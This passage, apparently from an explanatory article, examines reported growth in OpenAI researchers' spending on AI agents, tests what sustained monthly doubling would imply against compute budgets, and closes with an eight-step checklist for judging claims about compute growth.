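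Use grew quickly, so a more expensive model can't be the only reason the dollar figure rose. OpenAI reports that the agents' total running time was less than its researchers' total working time before June and 3.1 times as much by mid-August. Staff may have handed over many tasks at once because a new model could do them, or they may have been handing over more every week.

A few more months of data would help distinguish the two explanations. If the median kept doubling every month from mid-August, it would reach $4,800 a day by mid-November. If access to a new model caused a single jump, the median would stay much closer to $600.

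Twelve monthly doublings would multiply use by 4,096. The median researcher would then use about $2.5 million worth of agents a day, or $900 million a year. A thousand such researchers would use $900 billion worth of agents a year, nearly as much as the world's AI capital expenditure in 2026.

OpenAI would reach its own limit sooner. Its president, Greg Brockman, has said it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If a thousand researchers each used $600 a day, and if customer prices equalled OpenAI's costs, agents would account for 0.4 per cent of that budget. By the formula for a growing share, if agents' use doubled every month, it would take up the whole budget in about nine months, even if the budget tripled every year. Monthly doubling may well have happened for a while, since agents started from such a small share, but it is weak evidence about growth in compute as a whole.

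### Checking the next claim

1. Find out what the claim counts. Chips, dollars, watts and operations grow at different rates, and so do yearly sales and the total stock.

2. Convert the claimed growth to doublings a year. If it comes from a single quarter, compare that quarter with the same one a year earlier.

3. Repeat the calculation with an earlier and a later starting date. Leave out incomplete quarters, and use only companies that the data cover throughout.

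4. Look for a one-off cause, such as a new chip generation, a large lease or the release of a new model, and recalculate growth without it.

5. Check a series from the other side of the transaction. Compare chip sales with the buyers' spending, and allow for the months between delivery and use.

6. If the claim concerns one company or one use, estimate its share of the total and work out how long it could keep growing at that pace.

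7. Work out what another year of the claimed growth would cost, and whether anyone has started the factories and data centres it would need.

8. Write down what the next two quarters should look like if growth has sped up and if it hasn't, then compare both forecasts with the new figures.
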